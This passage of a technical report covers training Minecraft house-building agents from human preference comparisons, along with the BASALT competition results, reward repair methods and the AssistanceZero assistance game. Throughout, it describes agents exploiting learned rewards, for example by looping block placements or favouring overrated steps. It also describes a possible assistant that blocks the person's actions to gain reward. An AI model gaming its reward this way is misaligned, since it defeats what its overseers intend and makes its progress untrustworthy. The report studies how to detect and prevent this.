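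In a small grid world, averaging five reward models fixed the problem. Every new agent did at least as well as the original, while some agents trained with a single model got almost no reward. Single networks gave some unfamiliar situations very high scores for no good reason, and averaging made those scores less extreme. McKinney and colleagues warn that the same fix may not work on larger problems. But a trainer can easily keep the early, clumsy clips in the data, and can occasionally train a new agent from scratch to check that it can still learn the task from the reward model.

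### Learned reward against the true score

After training, Ibarz and colleagues also checked the reward models directly by plotting the learned reward against the game score, each summed over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps. Perfect agreement would put every point on a straight line. With simulated answers, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, and generally better over 1,000 steps.

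Q\*bert shows why a reward model can look better over longer stretches. Over 25 steps, the model trained on human answers missed fine distinctions, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps these errors hardly mattered, and the learned reward followed the score well.

The plots show the behaviour of agents that had already trained successfully, so that result may be less encouraging for long tasks than it seems. A reward model's overestimates and underestimates can cancel as long as nothing favours one over the other. An agent that keeps training on a fixed reward model favours the overestimates, because it gains by repeating the steps that the model overrates. Ibarz and colleagues blame the coarser agreement over short stretches for making the reward model exploitable in games where the timing of rewards matters. Also, 1,000 steps of Atari last only 67 seconds,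 about a sixth of the time a person takes to build a BASALT house.

Human answers agreed less well with the score in three games. In Pong and Breakout, raters favoured hitting the ball. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. If one clip is worth 10 points, a simulated rater gives the same answer whether the other is worth 11 or 100. Along with the missing episode boundaries, this contributed to the failure in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to surface. The comparisons didn't show how much more the player earns by collecting all the divers and bringing them up than by shooting enemies. The agents scored about 500, against 12,400 for the same algorithm with the true reward. That algorithm had the advantage of receiving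 the reward at every step, but new comparisons throughout training never fixed the problem. A builder could similarly learn that finishing a roof is better than laying one more neat plank without learning that it is far better.

### Starting from demonstrations

An agent that starts with random moves gives raters almost nothing to compare. Ibarz and colleagues therefore had their agents imitate recordings of an expert player before they asked for any comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained with comparisons but no demonstrations made no progress. Across their experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and even a fifth of the recordings, often a single episode, helped significantly.

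Demonstrations can also supply comparisons without anyone labeling them. The researchers paired each early clip of the agent with a random clip of the expert and counted the expert's as better, which added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500. This helped in the games that need exploration and hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator had played poorly. In building tasks, many of these automatic comparisons would be wrong, because a random clip of a good builder may show the player sorting through materials.

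Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, followed the same order in *Bleeding Edge*, a 3D console game. Players cross an island to one of three jump pads, and the researchers wanted an agent that always chose a particular one. They first trained it to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play, and it then reached one of the pads 56% of the time. Imitating 300 selected recordings raised that to 89%. They then used a program to rank the agent's attempts, and built a reward model on top of the agent's own network so that the reward model didn't have to learn visual features from scratch. It reached over 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons. Reinforcement learning then taught the agent to reach the left pad consistently.

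Here, unlike in the robot tasks, agents generally performed better when trained with more accurate reward models. One likely reason is that the researchers adjusted only the last layer of the agent's network, which kept its behaviour close to that in the reward model's training data.

The right pad was harder, and success stalled at around 40%. Only 1% of the imitation agent's successful trips to that pad had started on the right-hand side, so the agent hardly ever got a reward to learn from when it started there. The researchers fixed this by having the agent imitate the top fifth of its attempts, as scored by the reward model, before reinforcement learning. House-building demonstrations could leave similar gaps, for example if few of them take place in snowy villages. The jump-pad task takes about ten seconds, so it doesn't test whether the method works over a long build.

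### Repairing a faulty reward

When exploitation appears, the trainer can start again or correct the existing reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method for correcting a handwritten reward. The method keeps the original reward and adds a learned correction, g, at each step. It also needs a reference policy, which can be weak, such as an agent that has imitated a few demonstrations.

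Each round begins by training an agent on the corrected reward. Raters then compare whole attempts by this agent with whole attempts by the reference policy, and the method refits g to all the answers so far:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{preferences}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

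Here g(τ) is the total correction over an attempt τ. The second term discourages any change where the original reward already matched the rater's preference. The third applies where the two differed, and discourages raising the score of the attempt the rater preferred.

Suppose the original reward gives 10 to a house made of stone stolen from a villager's wall and 6 to a plain house built by the reference policy, but raters prefer the plain one. The correction could raise the 6 or lower the 10. Raising the 6 would teach the agent to copy the reference policy. Lowering the 10 removes the reward for theft without changing the rewards for other ways of building that nobody has compared yet.

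The paper tests this on watering tomatoes in a grid world, merging traffic, dosing insulin and setting pandemic restrictions, each with a reward that agents are known to exploit. After two rounds, the method did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic. Each round took 361 comparisons for tomatoes and traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic, and a program answered them all. That is a lot of comparisons, though fewer than learning a reward from scratch would take. On the tomato task, a reward model learned from scratch still rewarded every visit to a tomato, not just the first, after 1,800 comparisons, so the agent kept circling back to a single tomato.

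The original reward has to contain some useful information, since the method failed on the tomato task when it started from a random network. A repair can also fail under longer training. On the insulin task, an agent eventually got worse again when it was trained for much longer than during the repair. And because the method doesn't change the reward when the rankings are correct, it can produce an agent that beats the reference policy but is still far from the best.

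For a building agent, the original reward could be code that checks a block map for walls, a roof and a doorway. The paper doesn't test repairs to a reward model learned from clips. Each round's 361 comparisons pair every one of one policy's 19 attempts with every one of the other's 19. At the BASALT raters' pace of 375 seconds, comparing every pair would take 38 hours. Watching each of the 38 builds once would take about four hours, and ranking them would give the result of every comparison.

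### Why fresh clips catch less in a long build

Collecting new comparisons during training worked in Atari because exploitation there tends to last for much of the game. If an agent spends its whole game in a loop, almost any clip will show it. But a building agent can ruin a house in a single moment and work neatly for the rest of the episode, so most clips won't include the mistake.

The schedule in the Atari experiments averages one comparison about every 7,350 steps, or roughly one per house. The two random 34-step clips in each comparison would cover less than 1% of an average build. If the agent sealed the doorway in 100 houses, raters would see it place the block that sealed it about once, in a clip that would look like someone finishing a wall.

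Bad plans are even harder to catch. In the earlier example of walls under a rock overhang, every clip of the walls looks fine, so each new round of answers reinforces the reward that led to the bad site. New rounds of answers stopped exploitation in Atari, but here they could make it worse.

No published experiment seems to have tested continued labelling on builds of this length, so this argument is a prediction. If it's right, raters should spend some of their time on whole builds, especially those with the highest predicted reward, since any behaviour the model overrates will be concentrated there. When raters dislike one of these builds, the trainer can find the steps that earned the most reward and ask the raters about them while showing the finished house.

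### Signs to watch for

The clearest sign of exploitation is predicted reward that rises while raters' judgments of whole episodes don't improve. To check for this, the trainer saves a copy of the agent at intervals and asks raters to compare houses built by the old and new versions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the predicted return has gone up by 3, the new houses should win about 95% of the time, or 19 pairs out of 20. If they win only 10, the reward model is rewarding something that raters don't value. Comparing 20 pairs takes a little over two hours.

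For the test to work, the same version of the reward model has to score both agents, and the comparison has to use raw scores, because refitting and rescaling change what a difference of 3 means. The raters' verdicts also have to stay out of the training data, or the reward model will learn to agree with the raters on the houses meant to test it.

Software can detect other signs of exploitation without raters. It can record the block map at every change and count how often the map returns to an earlier state, which would reveal an agent that keeps placing and removing the same block. A similar test on the tomato agent's position would have caught it. Some repetition is normal because builders correct mistakes and take down scaffolding, so the trainer needs to compare the count with the same count for human demonstrations.

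A cruder measure is the number of blocks placed divided by the number still standing at the end. A builder who places 240 blocks, 60 of them scaffolding, and leaves 180 standing has a ratio of about 1.3. An agent that places 1,500 and leaves 40 has a ratio of 37.5, which is high enough that someone should watch the video. This measure can detect slow loops that raters can't see in clips, but it misses an agent that looks at the sky or builds a neat sealed box.

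These counts are safer as alarms than as penalties subtracted from the reward. In a similar approach, Tien and colleagues used a second network to penalise their agent for straying from the behaviour in the training data. The agent learned to exploit the penalty as well, and performed even worse.

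## How well agents trained from human feedback have built

Comparing an agent's new houses with its old ones shows only whether training is helping. To judge how good the houses are, raters have to compare the agent with other agents and with people, as the BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 did for the village house and three easier tasks.

### Turning verdicts into a rating

In each comparison, a rater watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and decided which had done better. The organisers turned these verdicts into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. TrueSkill describes what it knows about each agent's skill as a bell curve. The mean, μ, is the current estimate, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how uncertain that estimate is. Leaving draws aside, the predicted probability that agent A beats agent B is

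$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and β sets how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, only the gap between two agents matters. A win raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's. Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill to Elo partly because it tracks uncertainty, so a new agent's rating moves quickly and an established agent's moves slowly. They also used the ratings to choose which pair of videos would reduce the uncertainty most.

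To combine ratings across tasks, the organisers subtracted the average rating on each task and divided by the standard deviation across agents. If that standard deviation was below 1, they divided by 1 instead to avoid magnifying tiny differences.

Shah and colleagues warn that the resulting scores have no meaning outside the group of agents that raters compared, so nobody can use them to tell whether houses improved between 2021 and 2022. A high score also doesn't guarantee a finished house, because an agent that puts up three walls will win most of its comparisons if every other agent wanders off.

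### The 2021 competition

The table shows the best entry on each task in 2021, along with the organisers' baseline, which simply imitated demonstrations.

| Task | Best entry | Its score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | obsidian | 1.07 | −0.26 |
| Make a waterfall | KAIROS | 2.81 | −0.43 |
| Build an animal pen | NotYourRL | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Build a village house | mina | 0.18 | −0.12 |

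On the house-building task, the best agent scored only 0.30 points above the worst, which was the baseline. With a spread this small, the organisers must have divided the scores by 1, so these are raw TrueSkill points. The uncertainty in each agent's rating was typically about 0.7. With TrueSkill's default settings and no draws, a lead of 0.30 means winning about 52% of comparisons. The ranking is therefore mostly noise, and Shah and colleagues conclude that teams made little progress on the task. Even at finding caves, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

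The overall winner, KAIROS, was a hybrid system from Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues. A hand-written controller moved the agent through the stages of each task. It chose the next stage using a network that sorted the agent's view into twelve classes, such as caves, mountains and animals. The team trained this network on about 82,000 images labelled by people. A second component estimated the agent's position from its actions and Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.3 metres a second, which partly made up for the lack of a map. The agent learned to walk to a good spot by imitating people, and scripts handled most of the rest.

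KAIROS, which used a controller to keep track of the stages of a task, did very well at making waterfalls, where the agent mainly has to find a high place and pour out a bucket of water. It scored −0.06 on building a house, so the controller was not enough for that task.

Obsidian, which placed second, relied entirely on imitation and used a network with memory. In the waterfall task, the memory helped the agent stay near its waterfall and end the episode instead of walking away. Obsidian scored 0.15 on the house task.

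NotYourRL, which placed third, saw no visible improvement from its reward model. Its automatic rules always ranked human clips above the agent's clips, the agent's clips above random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks. But a network can do that by recognising human-looking camera movement and signs that time has passed, without learning anything about building. The team submitted an agent trained only by imitation instead of the reward-trained one.

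None of the top teams collected human feedback while their agents trained, although the rules allowed ten hours of it. The 2021 results therefore provide very little evidence about rewards learned from people's comparisons.

### The 2022 competition

For 2022, the organisers gave every team a better starting point by providing OpenAI's VPT, a large network that had already learned to play Minecraft from videos of people. They also added two expert players and an agent acting at random to the ratings, which makes the scores easier to interpret. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

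| Task | Best entry | Baseline | Random agent | Two people | Comparisons ending in a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 0.56 | −0.43 | −1.80 | 1.94 and 2.52 | 28% |
| Make a waterfall | 1.21 | −0.23 | −1.29 | 1.94 and 2.42 | 31% |
| Build an animal pen | 0.28 | −0.19 | −1.14 | 2.46 and 2.52 | 44% |
| Build a village house | 1.11 | −0.42 | −1.16 | 2.28 and 2.34 | 44% |

In 2021, 80% of comparisons had ended in a draw. The later drop in draws suggests that agents had become easier to tell apart, but the organisers had also switched from a few contractors to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, so the new raters may have been more willing to pick a winner.

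GoUp, which won overall, scored 1.11 on the house task, well above the best score for the animal pen. The next best house entry scored only 0.04. The difference seems to come from how GoUp built.

| House builder | How it chose its building actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GoUp | Scripts for pillars, walls and doors | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | Copied a person's actions from the most similar moment in the demonstrations | 0.04 |
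| voggite | Imitation, with more weight on rare but important actions | −0.18 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward learned from comparisons of videos | −0.36 |
| Baseline | Imitation | −0.42 |

GoUp's agent, the best house builder in the competition, walked around using a version of VPT until a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled images detected flat ground. A script then tested the spot by making the agent act and checking how the picture changed. The script could dig or place blocks to level the site, and if that failed, the agent moved on. Once it had a site, the agent built each part of the house using fixed sequences of actions that its programmers had written, rather than ones it had learned. It used straight lines in the picture to correct the direction it was facing.

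KAIROS came closest to the method this report covers. People compared videos of the agent attempting the task, and the team fitted a reward to their answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, using VPT to process the images. The agent then learned to imitate the demonstrations and to maximise the learned reward at the same time. Extra penalties kept it close to the demonstrations and stopped its policy from changing too quickly.

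KAIROS scored 0.06 above the baseline on the house-building task, but its average over all four tasks was lower, at −0.36 against the baseline's −0.32. The organisers still gave the team a research prize because it had followed the competition's intent of learning from human feedback.

The limits on training may explain much of this result. Finalists could use at most ten hours of human feedback and four days on one Nvidia K80 graphics processor for all four tasks. BASALT raters took 375 seconds to compare two houses. At that rate, ten hours allows 96 comparisons, or 24 per task if a team divides its time equally. Raters who only had to pick a winner would have been faster, but training Hopper to do a backflip took 900 comparisons, and a backflip is much easier to judge from a clip than a house is.

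### Was the reward at fault, or the agent?

A builder can fail because it is rewarded for the wrong houses or because it can't carry out a good plan. The BASALT results suggest that lack of skill was the first obstacle. The baseline, UniTeam and voggite didn't learn a reward from comparisons, and they still built far worse than people. GoUp scored much higher after programmers supplied the building actions. Milani and colleagues observe that the 2022 agents could all move around the world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

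Building is hard to learn partly because of the controls. The agents used a mouse and keyboard at 20 steps a second, and collecting a single log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent has to get thousands of small movements right before a rater sees anything like a wall. If every attempt ends in a few scattered blocks, the reward model can't learn what makes a good house from comparisons between them.

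But agents can still complete long tasks with these controls. One of the VPT models obtains a diamond in 20% of its attempts, and code can reward that long task step by step. This suggests that a usable reward would help a skilled agent a good deal.

Researchers could separate the two causes by having the same agent build a house from an exact plan, with code rewarding every correct block. If it still failed, the reward could not be the main problem. None of the BASALT entries tried this, so it is unclear how much of KAIROS's failure came from its reward. With so few comparisons and such a weak builder, KAIROS's result is poor evidence against learning from human preferences.

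The ratings can also hide which part of a task went wrong. According to Milani and colleagues, GoUp created waterfalls about as often as people did but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. Scripts handled the part of the task that is easy to specify, but the agent still did worse than people on the parts that depend on taste. No agent beat the people on any question that raters answered.

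### Smaller experiments with preferences

In a student project at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, two simulated robots did learn to build from one person's comparisons, but in a much simpler world. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for the Construction of Spanning Structures*, El Amrani had the robots take turns placing hexagonal blocks to bridge a gap. The world is a flat grid of 15 by 15 cells with gravity and friction. The robots use at most 15 blocks, and an attempt ends when the bridge stands by itself, the structure collapses or two blocks collide. Because an attempt takes only a few seconds to watch, the person compared whole attempts.

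Each run had a budget of 400 comparisons over 20 rounds. In the main version, the reward model learned only six weights, one for each of six features that an earlier project had chosen by hand. These features recorded whether the robots had placed a block, brought the two sides closer, succeeded, or failed, and how many contacts the new block made. El Amrani also tried a convolutional network, which had to learn the relevant features from the grid.

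| Reward used to train the builder | Bridges completed | Average return under the earlier project's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier project's hand-tuned reward | 100% | 6.03 |
| Six weights, program's answers | 100% | 6.17 |
| Six weights, a person's answers | 100% | 5.00 |
| Convolutional network, program's answers | 0% | −1.32 |

Four hundred verdicts on whole attempts are plenty for fitting six weights, especially when one of the features already detects success, but they were far too few for the network, at least in the time available. One run with the network took more than five days. An agent that builds houses would need something closer to the network, because nobody has a feature that detects a good village house.

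The person's answers also produced a small version of the problems described earlier. In the first rounds, most attempts failed at the first or second block, so the person preferred the more elaborate ones, even when some blocks were in nonsensical places. The reward model learned to give a bonus for placing any block. This bonus made the agent worse at bridging small gaps, where extra blocks only get in the way. The bonus was shrinking when technical problems stopped the run after 11 of 20 planned rounds. El Amrani ran most of the tests only once, so small differences between their results mean little.

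Two other projects used human preferences to train agents in Minecraft itself. In *Human-Guided Phasic Policy Gradient in Minecraft*, a master's thesis from the University of Stavanger, Valvik fine-tuned a pretrained agent with a reward learned from human preferences. The fine-tuning used Phasic Policy Gradient, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy and the estimate of future reward in separate phases. Valvik reports significant improvements on complex tasks but says imitation also improved the agent, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the learned reward.

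The other project, *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023), came from members of the KAIROS team and moved from village houses to a much shorter task, collecting up to four logs from trees. The researchers recorded 25 demonstrations and started every attempt in the same place in the same world. The method always treats a clip of a person as better than a clip of the agent, so no one had to compare clips. DIP-RL performed competitively with imitation and with an agent rewarded for the actual number of logs it collected.

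The assumption is reasonable while the agent is bad at the task. Once the agent chops as well as a person, its clips are still labeled worse in every comparison, and the reward model can only fit those labels by finding some irrelevant difference, such as how smoothly the camera turns. Novoseller and colleagues chose a task that the game can score, so they could check what the agent had learned. That choice also means their experiment avoids the vagueness that makes building houses a hard task.

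### Building alongside a person

All of these methods fit a reward first and then treat it as the goal. In an assistance game, the agent instead works with a person who knows the goal, and both receive the same reward. The agent stays uncertain about the goal while it works, so it has a reason to watch what the person does and to hold back when it can't tell what they want.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied this to building houses in a simplified version of Minecraft. The person sees a transparent plan of the house, while the assistant sees only the blocks placed so far and the person's actions. The world measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and has ten block types, including air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A correct placement or removal adds 1 to the reward, and an incorrect one subtracts 1.

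This reward is the change in a potential, defined as the negative of the number of block changes still needed to finish the house. The assistant therefore can't gain by repeatedly placing and removing the same block.

AssistanceZero trains a network to predict which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of actions, using these predictions to estimate their reward. Suppose a correct block earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If the network assigns an 80% probability to a plank belonging in a certain place, the expected reward for putting one there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the assistant should probably do it. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait until the person has built a little more.

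PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. As an assistant without the plan, it learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early placements were wrong and lost reward. The best of many adjusted versions built only 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero with the same simulated person. In this world, one action places a block of a chosen type at a chosen position, so PPO failed without knowing the goal even though it didn't need skill with a mouse.

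The researchers created their simulated people from just 18 recorded sessions with five players, combining imitation with planning so that the simulated people built at about human speed. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted the person's next action and took it when its confidence was high, much like autocomplete. The other was the same network after further training on recordings of an expert human assistant.

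| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

After a practice round, sixteen real people then built the same house alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

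This is the strongest result for learned builders among these experiments. It doesn't show that assistance games work better than reward models trained on comparisons, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test such a reward model. They argue that the usual method is designed for a single agent, and that raters would struggle to judge isolated actions when more than half of an assistant's actions are movements. Raters could compare longer stretches of joint building, but that would bring back the credit assignment problem.

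The assistance game also needs an exact plan during training, which the village house task doesn't provide. A program uses the plan to score every block. The plans come from a collection of houses that people had already built, scaled down where necessary to fit a space of 9 by 8 by 8 blocks. A request for a house "in the style of the village" doesn't specify a plan, and the person making it may not know which house they want until they see it. A trainer could use a large set of finished village houses as possible goals, but the assistant would then learn only the kinds of house in that set.

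An assistance game can also go wrong if the designer changes the reward. To help PPO, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may get more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

### Builders that write code

A language model can build from a text request without playing the game. It writes a program that lists which block goes where, and software places the blocks. On MC-Bench, a public website, two language models respond to the same request this way, and visitors vote for the build they prefer before they learn which model made it. The site ranks the models by these votes, much as BASALT ranked agents by raters' verdicts.

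Such a ranking has the same limits as TrueSkill scores, and it measures something different from the experiments above. A model that ranks highly makes builds that voters like, but this may come from what it learned about buildings and code in its general training. Its rank therefore doesn't show how well a reward learned from people's votes can train a builder. The BASALT and AssistanceZero agents date from 2021 to 2025, so they don't show what the language models of late 2026 could do with the village house.

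Writing code avoids several of the difficulties of learning from clips. The builder doesn't need to handle a mouse, so a bad house is more likely to come from a bad design than from clumsy movements. The reward model can read the full list of blocks, including the back wall and the doorway. Placing a block and removing it again earns nothing, because raters judge only the finished build. Raters also work faster because they don't have to watch the construction.

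Credit assignment also gets easier, although raters still judge the whole house. A trainer can change the part of the program that makes the roof, rerun the program and ask raters to compare two houses that are otherwise identical. Their answers then reflect the roof and how well it suits the walls. An agent playing the game with a mouse would rarely produce such a pair, because no two of its attempts go the same way.

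Voters may still disagree about what looks good. If they see a build for only a few seconds, they may also favour size and decoration over what the request asked for, and a model trained on their votes would learn to exploit that preference by building large, showy houses.

Building on an empty plot also leaves out half of the BASALT task, which is to choose a suitable site and avoid damaging the village. A trainer could include that half by giving the model a map of a real village and running its program there. Software could then check for damage, but raters would still have to judge whether the house fits in with the houses around it.
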